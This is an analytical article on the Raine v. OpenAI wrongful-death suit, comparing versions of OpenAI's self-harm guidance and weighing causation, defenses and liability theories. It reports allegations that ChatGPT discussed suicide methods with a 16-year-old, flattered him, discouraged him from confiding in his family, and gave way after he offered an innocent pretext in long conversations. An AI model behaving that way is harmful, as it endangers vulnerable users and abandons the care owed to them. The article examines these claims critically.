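# The amended complaint in Raine v. OpenAI and the changes to ChatGPT's self-harm guidance

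## What is the Raine case, and what did the amended complaint add?

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a wrongful-death lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court, case number CGC-25-628528. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it on August 26, 2025 against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the death of their son Adam. He died by suicide at 16 on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT that his parents say encouraged him. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), though another chatbot company, Character.AI, already faced a similar one. On October 22, 2025, the Raines filed an amended complaint, which mainly added an allegation that OpenAI had twice deliberately loosened ChatGPT's written guidance on self-harm to keep people using the chatbot. Other families have also sued, and Nisa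 Khan reported in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on December 1, 2026 that they were still litigating in San Francisco.

The defendants are three OpenAI entities (the nonprofit parent, the company that builds and sells ChatGPT, and the one that owns the technology), chief executive Sam Altman, and twenty people or firms the family cannot yet name. Ten are employees who allegedly cut safety testing short, and the other ten are investors who allegedly pressed for an early launch. The parents sue both for their own loss and as successors to the claims Adam could have brought had he lived, a distinction that affects damages.

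By the family's account, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024, and that fall he also asked it about universities and the rules for new drivers. He then started writing about loneliness and numbness, and in December he told the chatbot that he had thought about suicide. The Raines allege that ChatGPT answered his questions about methods from January 2025, continued after he showed it evidence of an attempt in March, and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. Some replies included crisis resources such as the US helpline 988, but many did not, according to Fortune's (2025) summary of the allegations. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death.

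### GPT-4o and the Model Spec

The ChatGPT model used in these conversations was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024 and which handles text, images and audio. It came with a memory feature, on by default, that carried personal details from one chat to the next.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI first published it on May 8, 2024, replacing the "Snapshot of ChatGPT Model Behavior Guidelines" of July 2022 (the 2022 guidelines), and has revised it since. It sets out what Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) calls "intended behavior". The guidance is meant to reach the model through training; the model does not execute it line by line like a program. A model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. Developers then have people write or rate sample answers, with written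 guidance on what a good answer looks like, and training adjusts the model to make the favored kind of answer more likely. The resulting tendency can be strong in situations that resemble the training examples and weaker elsewhere.

The passage that the Raines reproduce from the 2022 guidelines seems to address human trainers, since it tells "you" to take on a task in which "the Assistant" should refuse. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) also describes these as guidelines for training ChatGPT.

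The family's lawyers write that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT, and Jay Edelson, who leads the team, told Ostrovsky that "if you give a computer contradictory rules, there are going to be problems." Describing the change as programming leaves out a step that the lawyers would have to prove, namely that a change in the document changed the training, and that the training changed the replies. We can learn from a publication date when the public could read a text, but not when, or how thoroughly, OpenAI trained a particular model to follow it.

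### The August complaint

The case that Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues (2025), in the original *Complaint*, put forward was mostly about haste and product design.

The lawyers allege that in spring 2024 Altman learned that Google would unveil a new version of its Gemini model on May 14, and moved GPT-4o's launch from later in the year to May 13. To meet that date, OpenAI allegedly compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. When safety staff asked for more time for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), Altman allegedly overruled them personally. The lawyers attribute the one-week figure only to unnamed "reports", but they give more evidence that the process was rushed. They quote an OpenAI employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. They also quote the company's preparedness team, which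 assesses catastrophic risks, describing the testing as "squeezed". None of this establishes what a longer review would have found about self-harm.

Another allegation about testing is based on OpenAI's own system card, a report on a model's safety tests, for GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, published in August 2025. The lawyers infer from it that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single questions, on which it scored 100 percent in the category for self-harm instructions. The same model scored 73.5 percent on tests that used conversations of many messages. Adam's conversations were also many messages long, so this allegation is more directly relevant to the case than the launch party is.

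The August complaint also lists design features of ChatGPT that allegedly fostered dependence: memory, human-like expressions of empathy, flattery and agreement with the user, replies that invited another message, and constant availability. The family argues that OpenAI chose these features to lengthen sessions and that teenagers are especially susceptible to them.

According to the family, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 of Adam's messages, but OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. Of the flagged messages, 181 scored above 50 percent confidence and 23 above 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

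Just over half of the 377 flags scored 50 percent or less, and the last photograph Adam uploaded, which the family treats as the plainest warning, scored zero. It's also unclear where the scores came from. The lawyers present them as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but they filed the figures with the first complaint, before either side could demand the other's documents through discovery. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run Adam's chats through it themselves. If they did, the figures show what OpenAI could have detected, but it's still unknown what its systems detected at the time.

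The family's argument that OpenAI could have intervened relies on a comparison with copyright. Their lawyers point out that ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of a book still in copyright, and they describe this as stopping the conversation. In their examples, however, ChatGPT only declines a single request, and in one case offers to help with something else. This is decent evidence that OpenAI could train a model to refuse a category of request reliably, but weaker evidence of a working mechanism for ending a chat, which is one of the things the family wants a court to order.

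### What the October filing added

The *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues, 2025) kept nearly all of this and added about seven pages on the guidance. It alleges that in May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI dropped a 2022 guideline to answer certain requests with a refusal such as "I can't answer that", and told the model to stay in conversations about self-harm. It also alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved them to a section that urged care. The lawyers say OpenAI made both changes deliberately to raise engagement, and that Adam's use of ChatGPT climbed steeply after the second.

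The dates, as the family gives them:

- July 2022: OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, with the refusal rule.
- May 8, 2024: the first Model Spec replaces them.
- May 13, 2024: OpenAI launches GPT-4o.
- September 2024: Adam begins using ChatGPT regularly.
- February 12, 2025: OpenAI revises the Model Spec.
- April 11, 2025: Adam dies.
- August 26, 2025: his parents sue.
- October 22, 2025: they file the amended complaint.

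Adam began using ChatGPT regularly four months after the first change, so his chats can't be used to compare its responses before and after that change. Only the February revision fell within the period of his conversations.

The new allegations are also hard to reconcile with some of the old ones. In August the lawyers wrote that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, and that this conflicted with another instruction to assume that users mean well. The amended complaint keeps that passage, then states sixteen paragraphs later that the Model Spec abolished the refusal rule. Both could be true if the first concerns requests for instructions and the second concerns talk about feelings, but the lawyers don't make that distinction; they read the old rule as a ban on any discussion of the subject. Elsewhere they date the rule's removal to February 2025 instead of May 2024.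 Such slips are common in long pleadings and need not defeat the complaint, but they do suggest that the lawyers added a new theory to an old draft.

### The claims and the relief

The seven causes of action are the same in both versions:

1. Strict product liability for a defective design. The family need not prove carelessness, only that GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits.
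2. Strict product liability for failure to warn users and parents of known or knowable dangers.
3. Negligence in the design, which does require a failure to take reasonable care.
4. Negligence in failing to warn.
5. Violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, against the OpenAI companies only. The lawyers cite the state's crime of aiding or encouraging a suicide and its ban on practicing psychology without a license.
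6. Wrongful death, for what the parents themselves have lost.
7. A survival action, which carries forward the claims that Adam would have had.

The first two depend on treating ChatGPT as a "product" in the legal sense, which the lawyers assert in a single sentence.

The family asks for a jury trial, compensation in amounts to be set at trial, punitive damages, and a refund of Adam's ChatGPT subscription. It also wants an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to verify ages, obtain parents' consent for minors, and provide parental controls. ChatGPT would have to end conversations automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up, and refuse questions about methods in a way users can't get around. OpenAI would have to tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, warn about psychological dependence, limit marketing to minors, and undergo quarterly audits by an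 independent monitor. In the body of the amended complaint, the lawyers also ask for the deletion of models built from minors' conversations that OpenAI obtained without proper safeguards.

This list barely changed in October. The family asks that ChatGPT refuse questions about methods, which is narrower than the blanket ban on discussion that they now fault OpenAI for dropping.

### From reckless indifference to intentional misconduct

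In a news alert about the new filing, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the family's lawyers wrote that it "changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". Ostrovsky reported that the change could raise the damages. The change in the pleadings is smaller than the lawyers' description suggests, because the August complaint already accused the defendants of "oppression and malice" and sought punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are added to the plaintiff's compensation. The October complaint changed which facts the lawyers offer in support.

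Under California *Civil Code section 3294*, a plaintiff can recover punitive damages by proving oppression, fraud or malice with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the more-likely-than-not test in an ordinary civil claim. Malice can mean either an intent to injure or "despicable" conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. *CACI No. 3947. Punitive Damages*, the state's model jury instruction, explains that such disregard means the defendant was aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. So the Raines can seek punitive damages without having to show that anyone at OpenAI intended to harm Adam.

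The guidance allegation helps the plaintiffs' lawyers here because OpenAI could explain a hurried test as poor judgment under pressure, but rewriting an instruction takes a deliberate decision. The law also requires them to show that whoever made the edit knew it was probably dangerous. Someone who believed that a flat refusal would leave a suicidal user worse off could have made the same edit in good faith. On this point, the lawyers allege "on information and belief" that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises among users after May 2024. Plaintiffs use that phrase for something they believe but cannot yet document.

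If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must also have committed, authorized or ratified the misconduct. The lawyers name Altman personally in the allegation about the launch, but they do not say who ordered the two guidance changes. For those, they rely on a general claim that Altman directed OpenAI's safety policies.

If the family meets these requirements, any punitive damages would come through Adam's claims, not his parents'. Section 3294 allows punitive damages for a wrongful death only where the defendant has a felony conviction for the homicide, but California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 377.34* lets successors recover any punitive damages that the dead person could have won. Jurors consider how reprehensible the conduct was when they set the amount, so proof of a knowing choice could both make an award possible and increase it. Compensation for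 funeral costs or for the loss of Adam's company does not depend on OpenAI's state of mind.

The filing date also helps the family. California let successors recover damages for a dead person's pain and suffering only in suits filed from 2022 through 2025, with a narrow exception for some older cases. The state has since returned to its older rule, which excludes those damages (DLA Piper, 2026). The Raines sued four months before that period ended.

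## Did OpenAI loosen its guidance on self-harm, and did that change what ChatGPT did?

OpenAI loosened the guidance in one respect. By May 2024, it no longer told its trainers that ChatGPT should simply refuse self-harm content, and instead told them that ChatGPT should keep talking to people in distress. But both versions of the Model Spec that the family criticizes still banned ChatGPT from helping anyone harm themselves, and the February 2025 revision mostly moved that ban and added to it. No public evidence shows that either edit changed ChatGPT's replies to Adam, and some of the failures the family describes began before the February 2025 revision.

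| Text | Requests for harmful content | A user who expresses suicidal thoughts | The family's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 guidelines | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | No separate instruction in the passage the family cites | No discussion of suicide or self-harm at all |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Never "encourage or enable self-harm"; refuse questions about methods | Let the user feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, don't "change or quit the conversation" | Refusal rule abolished; keep talking no matter what |
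| Model Spec, February 2025 | The same ban, in a section of its own | Similar, in softer and longer wording; "never" change or quit the conversation | Self-harm no longer disallowed, only a matter for care |

### The 2022 guidelines

The *First Amended Complaint* includes an image of the refusal rule, which covers what to do if a user "requests inappropriate content". The rule lists seven categories of such content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political campaigning and malware. The self-harm category includes suicide and eating disorders.

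The lawyers read this as a ban on "any discussion" of the subject, even when users expressed suicidal thoughts. The wording gives that reading little support. Someone who writes that they feel hopeless isn't requesting content, and a reply that urges them to call a helpline doesn't promote, encourage or depict self-harm. The word that best supports the family's reading is "depicts". The self-harm category also has no exception for education or support, whereas the adult category excludes sex education and wellness, so a cautious trainer might have refused most questions about suicide. The lawyers also call the refusals "hard stops", but, as with the copyright requests, declining a message doesn't end a chat.

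OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* explains that human reviewers used these guidelines in fine-tuning, the later stage of training. OpenAI met the reviewers weekly to answer questions and clarify its guidance, and it published only the portion of the guidelines about political and controversial topics. It may therefore have had other instructions about users in crisis. The document has a July date, but OpenAI revised it in December 2022, according to Fortune (2023). The published text is good evidence of part of OpenAI's guidance in February 2023, when the company released it, but weaker evidence for the lawyers' claim that one categorical rule applied from July 2022 until May 2024.

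### The Model Spec of May 2024

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) separates rules, which developers and users can't override, from defaults, which they can. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a rule, listed under "Don't provide information hazards" alongside a ban on instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. In the example that follows, a user asks about suicide methods, and the approved answer declines and begins to offer help. The instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" is only a default.

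The lawyers' *News Alert* (2025) gets this ranking backwards, calling staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban on encouraging self-harm secondary. Their amended complaint quotes OpenAI's mental-health passage but leaves out the next sentence, which refers the reader back to the ban.

OpenAI's examples also clarify what it meant by quitting a conversation. In one answer OpenAI disapproved of, the assistant tells a user with suicidal thoughts that it is uncomfortable with the topic and changes the subject. In the approved answer, it sympathizes, suggests contacting a friend, relative or counselor, and gives the 988 number and a text line.

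Still, the examples give the family some support. OpenAI also disapproves of an answer in which the assistant says it isn't a therapist, encourages the user to find one, and gives a helpline number. That answer is fairly close to a refusal with a referral, and OpenAI was telling trainers it was undesirable. The guidance on eating disorders changed as well. The 2022 guidelines called for refusing content that encouraged them. In 2024, the approved reply to a user who wants to hide extreme dieting calls the plan unhealthy, but then offers "alternative ways to get to what you want". A trainer following the 2024 document would have produced different answers from one following the 2022 guidelines.

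The lawyers call the instructions to stay in the conversation and not encourage self-harm an "unresolvable contradiction". The instructions themselves don't seem contradictory to me, because a person can decline a request and keep talking, as crisis counselors do. It's more plausible that they conflict in training, where a model that learns from many examples of warm, continuing conversation might carry that habit into cases where it should refuse. The lawyers would need evidence from OpenAI's training data or tests to show that this happened.

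The lawyers also attribute some wording to the wrong version. They blame the rush before GPT-4o's launch for an instruction that forbade ChatGPT from asking users to clarify their intent. In the May 2024 text, OpenAI tells the assistant to ask clarifying questions when a request is markedly unclear. The prohibition appears in the text OpenAI published nine months later, in February 2025, in a section on illicit behavior. That text also contains the phrase "take extra care", which the lawyers link to the launch as well.

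### The Model Spec of February 2025

Second, the amended complaint alleges that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of "disallowed content". The May 2024 Model Spec had no list of that name. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) summarizes it as six rules, and the self-harm ban was a sentence inside one of them. The heading "Do not generate disallowed content" is from the new version, OpenAI (2025). The closest thing to an earlier list is the set of categories in the 2022 guidelines, which the family itself says OpenAI had already replaced.

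The allegation is partly true, though. OpenAI put information hazards on the new list, and it moved the self-harm ban out from under that heading. It may have had an innocent reason. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had recommended splitting the rule into one for catastrophic weapons and one for self-harm. But he wanted them apart because one was much more important to follow precisely, so a split doesn't rule out a drop in priority.

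OpenAI moved the ban to its own section, "Do not encourage self-harm", and marked it "Platform", the level of authority that neither developers nor users can override, so the move doesn't look like a demotion. The key sentence is unchanged. OpenAI added that the assistant should tell users that people and resources can help them, and should always advise seeking immediate help if they are in imminent danger. The sample refusal grew from a sentence and a half to several paragraphs and includes the 988 number. The Verge reported at the time, in an article that TechYes reproduces, that the new text barred the model from encouraging self-harm.

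In the amended complaint, the lawyers concede that the ban survived, but argue that OpenAI knew it didn't work. They go further in their *News Alert*, claiming that OpenAI "downgraded" the ban to a duty to try to prevent imminent harm, which left ChatGPT free to help with suicide as long as death wasn't immediate. That claim is wrong, because OpenAI's guidance covers imminent harm in a separate passage, whose examples include a gas leak, unstable scaffolding and an unattended stove.

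Moving the ban even closed a loophole. In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that the assistant should never refuse to transform or analyze material a user had supplied, "notwithstanding" the rules above, including the one on self-harm. In February 2025, it limited this exception to the restricted and sensitive content on the new list. Self-harm wasn't on that list, so the exception no longer applied to it. This matters, at least on paper, because some of the most serious exchanges in the complaint concern photographs that Adam uploaded.

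The family has a better case for a shift toward engagement in the mental-health passage, which did get softer, than in the disallowed list. In May 2024, the assistant was supposed to encourage users to seek support and provide crisis resources "when applicable". In February 2025, it was supposed to "gently encourage users to consider" additional support when appropriate, "and/or" provide crisis resources. OpenAI also changed the rule that the assistant "should not" change or quit the conversation to "should never". In a more general section, OpenAI wrote that the assistant should never refuse a request unless its chain of command (the ranking of instructions by authority) required it.

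The lawyers reduce the passage to three steps: acknowledge the emotion, reassure the user, and continue the conversation. They argue that ChatGPT's worst replies to Adam followed these steps exactly. But OpenAI also told ChatGPT in the same passage to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior", and in the self-harm section to point users toward other people. As the family describes them, the replies violated both instructions. If OpenAI's guidance contributed to the replies, it was because the model learned one part of the guidance better than another during training.

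### Did the guidance reach the model?

The published Model Spec can't have shaped GPT-4o at launch, so the link between document and model is less direct than the lawyers suggest. OpenAI published the first Model Spec five days before GPT-4o's launch and wrote that it had "not yet used" the document in its current form. The company planned to give it to the researchers and data labelers who produce training material.

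The contents of the Model Spec might have affected GPT-4o, because OpenAI wrote that parts of the Spec drew on documents it had already used in training. If the mental-health passage was one of those parts, OpenAI changed its practice before May 8, 2024, on a date that isn't publicly known. That would help the family show that the new approach affected GPT-4o, but it would weaken their claim that OpenAI removed a safeguard five days before the launch.

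OpenAI acknowledged a similar gap in February 2025, when it said that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Outside researchers now study such gaps, and *SpecEval* (2025) tests how closely models adhere to their makers' published specifications. OpenAI also runs its own tests, and it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it was releasing some of the prompts. Self-harm scores for successive versions of GPT-4o would show more about what changed than the wording of the guidance does.

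### Adam's use of ChatGPT

For evidence of an effect, the lawyers rely mainly on Adam's own use. In their *News Alert* they give figures for three months:

- January 2025: a few dozen chats a day, 1.6 percent of them with self-harm language.
- March 2025: 200 a day, 11 percent.
- April 2025: 300 a day, 17 percent.

"Chats" here seems to mean messages, since the amended complaint elsewhere uses "messages" for the April figure. The lawyers describe the change as a tenfold increase, which is right for the share (it rose by a factor of 10.6), but the number rose much more. If "a few dozen" means between 24 and 48, Adam's conversations in January contained less than one such message a day. They contained 22 a day in March and 51 in April, so the April number was roughly 65 to 130 times the January one.

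These numbers are hard to reconcile with the moderation flags, which the same lawyers say rose to just over 20 a week by April. Fifty-one messages a day would be about 357 a week. The lawyers may have counted ChatGPT's messages as well as Adam's, or used a broader definition of self-harm language than the moderation software does. It's also possible that 300 was a peak. The *First Amended Complaint* says in one paragraph that he sent more than 300 messages "in a single day" in his final weeks, and in another that he was sending that many per day by April. In any case, his use clearly rose steeply, and so did the amount that concerned self-harm.

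It's much less clear that the February revision was responsible. The lawyers give no figure for February, so we can't tell whether the rise began before or after the 12th. More importantly, the figures mostly measure Adam's state, and only indirectly how ChatGPT behaved. A teenager who was getting worse would probably write more, and more often about suicide, even to a chatbot that hadn't changed. ChatGPT's replies could also have made him worse, as his parents allege, without any change in the guidance. By then GPT-4o's memory held months of personal details, and OpenAI may have changed the model in other ways that spring.

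We can't separate these causes using one person's conversations, because we can't observe the same months without the revision. A better test would compare ChatGPT's answers to similar messages from many users shortly before and after OpenAI trained it on the new text. Giving identical conversations to older and newer versions of GPT-4o would be better still, because the user's messages would be the same for each version.

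The family allege that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with Adam by January 2025, when the May 2024 text was still current. That text included an example of refusing to answer a question about suicide methods. By the family's chronology, then, the February revision can't have started this behavior, though it might have made it worse.

### The rival explanation: long conversations

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement that suggested another cause. The *First Amended Complaint* quotes OpenAI as saying that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

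One reason to expect this is that a model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so an intimate tone or a concession can carry forward. Training that used mostly short examples would also do less to prepare it for hundreds of messages. ChatGPT can also lose part of a very long conversation. OpenAI explains in the February 2025 Model Spec that it cuts the history when the model can't process all of it, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant material, so a warning sign from much earlier might be missing.

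The scores that the lawyers cite from the GPT-5 system card also suggest that ChatGPT could have given harmful replies without any recent change in the guidance. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single prompts but 73.5 percent in multi-turn conversations, so it failed about one multi-turn test in four. If real conversations resembled the tests and failures were independent, a user who had ten of them would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one failure. Neither assumption is safe, partly because developers often choose test cases that are difficult.

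Conversation length may not explain the whole drop. The lawyers don't say whether the two tests used comparable requests, and if the multi-turn requests were also harder, some of the difference comes from that. OpenAI published the scores in August 2025, so we can't use them to determine whether GPT-4o did better in long conversations before the February revision. The scores also aren't enough to support the lawyers' inference that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single prompts before launch.

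Not every chatbot becomes more compliant as a conversation goes on. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes one model that pulled back from users as they revealed more. The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged users to reach out to someone, and it got better at acknowledging risk over the conversation. But it named specific resources, such as a crisis line, in only 41 percent of responses. Its withdrawal resembles the behavior that OpenAI's instruction not to quit the conversation was meant to prevent. The study suggests that long conversations can change a model's behavior in either direction, depending on how its developers trained it, so conclusions about GPT-4o must rest on evidence from that model.

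The family's lawyers accept that safeguards weaken in long conversations, but call this a "distraction" from OpenAI's decision to drop the refusal rule. They write that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, "not even in a first exchange". If the logs confirm this, it is the best evidence against OpenAI's explanation, because a safeguard that was missing from the start can't have weakened during the chat. ChatGPT's memory feature weakens this point a little, since a new chat could begin with details from old ones. A missing warning in a first exchange also wouldn't show that the guidance caused the failure, because both versions of the Model Spec called for crisis resources when someone mentioned suicide.

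OpenAI could still be at fault if ChatGPT's safeguards failed because they weaken in long conversations. The family also pleads negligence and defective design, and both claims could apply if OpenAI knew about the weakness while selling a product suited to such conversations. Whether the safeguards weakened this way matters most to the newer claim that OpenAI loosened them on purpose. In one exchange from March 2025, the lawyers say, ChatGPT first resisted and gave crisis resources, then complied after one more message in which Adam gave an innocent reason. They don't say how long that conversation had already been running.

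## How has OpenAI defended itself, and where does the case stand?

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says he was at risk before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke OpenAI's terms of use. The company doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it changed its guidance on self-harm. The case is now one of 33 before a single judge in San Francisco, and it hasn't gone to trial.

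### The answer of November 2025

OpenAI first responded in court on November 25, 2025, about five weeks after the Raines amended their complaint, according to *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025). It filed an answer, the document in which a defendant disputes the allegations and lists its defenses. An answer alone doesn't require a judge to decide whether the claims are legally valid. *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, an automated digest from Particle.news, describes OpenAI's answer as a general denial, which in California disputes every allegation at once.

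OpenAI's central defense is that a "full reading" of Adam's chats shows that ChatGPT didn't cause his death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company says Adam told ChatGPT that, for several years before he used it, he had had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts.

If Adam already had a history of suicidal thoughts, it's hard to argue that ChatGPT made a healthy teenager suicidal, but it could still have made his condition worse. The family has to show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in his death, not the only cause. His earlier suicidal thoughts would also make him the kind of user for whom OpenAI wrote its self-harm guidance.

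OpenAI also points to the people around Adam, saying he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out for help, including to people he trusted, and that they had ignored him. The evidence for this is Adam's own messages to the chatbot, which show how he felt but not what anyone around him saw or did. Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, responds that ChatGPT steered Adam away from telling his parents.

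This defense could help OpenAI even if it loses on causation. In California, a defendant pays damages for losses such as companionship only in proportion to its share of the fault, so OpenAI would owe less if jurors assigned some fault to others. But the messages could also hurt OpenAI, because they would mean it had a written record of a teenager saying nobody was responding to him.

### More than 100 referrals

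OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. These referrals are decent evidence that the model had learned the part of its guidance that called for them, and they make it harder to argue that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only to keep him talking.

The number is hard to interpret, though, without knowing how many referrals ChatGPT should have made. The family's lawyers say moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages. If ChatGPT made about 100 referrals, each in reply to a different flagged message, nearly three-quarters of the flagged messages got no referral.

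We'd also need to know what else ChatGPT wrote in those replies and what came next. In one exchange in March 2025, ChatGPT allegedly gave crisis resources and then complied with the request. OpenAI could count the first reply as a success, although the exchange as a whole was a failure.

### The terms of use

OpenAI attributes Adam's death partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It says that he needed a parent's consent because he was under 18, and that he got around its safeguards. Under OpenAI's terms, users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. They also may not ask for advice about self-harm. OpenAI also cited a clause against relying on ChatGPT as "a sole source of truth or factual information", according to an excerpt in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's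 *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*.

Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". I think the second claim goes too far, because OpenAI's guidance banned the kind of reply the family complains about. A better response for the family is that OpenAI foresaw this use. Misuse generally defeats a product liability claim in California only if the maker couldn't reasonably have anticipated it, and OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024 contained a sample question about suicide methods.

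OpenAI's claim that Adam bypassed the safeguards is also in some tension with its explanation that the safeguards can weaken in long conversations. If they had already weakened, he may not have needed to bypass them. OpenAI can plead both explanations, and both could be true of different chats, but they have different implications for who was at fault.

The other terms look less useful to OpenAI. If it relies on the requirement for parental consent, the family will ask what it did to check for consent. The clause about relying on ChatGPT for facts is mostly irrelevant, since the Raines aren't suing over factual errors. The terms also may not bind the people suing, because California lets minors cancel most contracts and Adam's parents are suing partly for their own loss.

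### Selective quotation

On the day it filed its answer, OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), expressing sympathy for the family and defending its decision to raise "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances. It wrote that the original complaint contained "selective portions" of his chats that needed more context. It said it had limited the sensitive material it cited publicly and had given the court the transcripts under seal.

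OpenAI's charge that the complaint quotes selectively is partly fair, since lawyers choose the most damaging passages for a complaint. But OpenAI also chose the excerpts in its public filing. The full transcripts would let a jury check both sides' counts and see what came before each reply.

In an update to the post on December 17, 2025, OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts under seal, and that the company would follow the court's decision about what to make public. If OpenAI described the family's choice accurately, the family was willing to let the public read at least some of the context that OpenAI accused it of leaving out.

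### The guidance allegation

Edelson accused OpenAI of ignoring the family's most damaging facts, including that it "twice changed its Model Spec", Davies reported. Published accounts of OpenAI's answer give him some support, since they describe no specific response on this point. OpenAI didn't mention the Model Spec in its post either, but there it was criticizing the original complaint, which didn't contain the allegation.

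This isn't an admission, since a general denial covers the guidance allegation too, and a defendant has good reason not to commit itself to a detailed account before its employees testify. OpenAI could also reply that both versions of the guidance banned encouraging or enabling self-harm. That wouldn't explain why OpenAI told ChatGPT not to leave these conversations, or what it knew about the risks at the time. Those questions matter most for punitive damages.

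### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

The two strict liability claims depend on ChatGPT being a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its court filings, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

Judges have disagreed about similar technologies:

- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a parent sued over the death of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. A federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product for the purposes of the claims, because the allegations focused on specific design features.
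- In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California trial judge found that Facebook was more like a service, since it connects its users, and dismissed a claim of negligent design.
- In the federal litigation over teenagers' social media addiction, a judge in California declined to classify whole platforms and looked at each disputed function separately.

None of these rulings binds the judge in the Raines' case. *Garcia* is the closest on the facts, and the reason given in *Jacobs*, that the platform's main function was to connect people with one another, doesn't describe ChatGPT. But *Garcia* was an early ruling, made at a stage when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

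The guidance allegation may help the Raines here, because an instruction for training a model is easier to describe as a design choice than a single reply is. The family also says OpenAI made this choice deliberately. The allegations about memory and flattery have the same advantage.

If the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims would fail and the family would have to prove negligence. That might also be difficult, because the claim dismissed in *Jacobs* was for negligence. The decision would also matter well beyond this case. Product liability law is already well developed, and some call it "highly punitive", according to slides from George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

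Even after a favorable ruling, the family would still have to prove a defect. The National Law Review suggests that the usual analysis may fit language models badly, because developers can't trace a given output to a specific piece of programming. It quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a rival developer, who wrote that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses certain words. So the Raines may do better to identify a safeguard OpenAI could have added than to look for the line of guidance that produced a given reply.

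Whatever the label, OpenAI could also invoke Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many suits over content that other people provide. Social media companies have often won with this defense, but it seems a poor fit for ChatGPT, which composes its own replies. In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that its users had a free-speech right to receive the chatbot's output. The judge let the company assert its users' rights but wasn't prepared to hold that the output was protected speech.

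### The memorial request and other discovery disputes

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for material about Adam's memorial. Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief* quotes part of the request, which sought "all documents relating to memorial services or events in the honor of the decedent". OpenAI wanted videos, photographs, eulogies and a list of attendees. Above the Law's scathing commentary, *OpenAI Asks Grieving Family For Funeral Guest List, Pictures, Videos* (2025), quotes the family's lawyers calling the request "intentional harassment".

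OpenAI doesn't appear to have given a public explanation. Its December update and *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) both say that it seeks only information relevant to the case, but neither mentions the memorial.

A defense lawyer could use an attendance list to identify friends, relatives and teachers who might testify about Adam's state of mind or whether he had asked them for help. Those witnesses could also help OpenAI dispute the allegation that ChatGPT isolated him. Speakers at a memorial may talk about why someone died and how close the family was. The family's closeness is relevant to damages for the loss of Adam's companionship.

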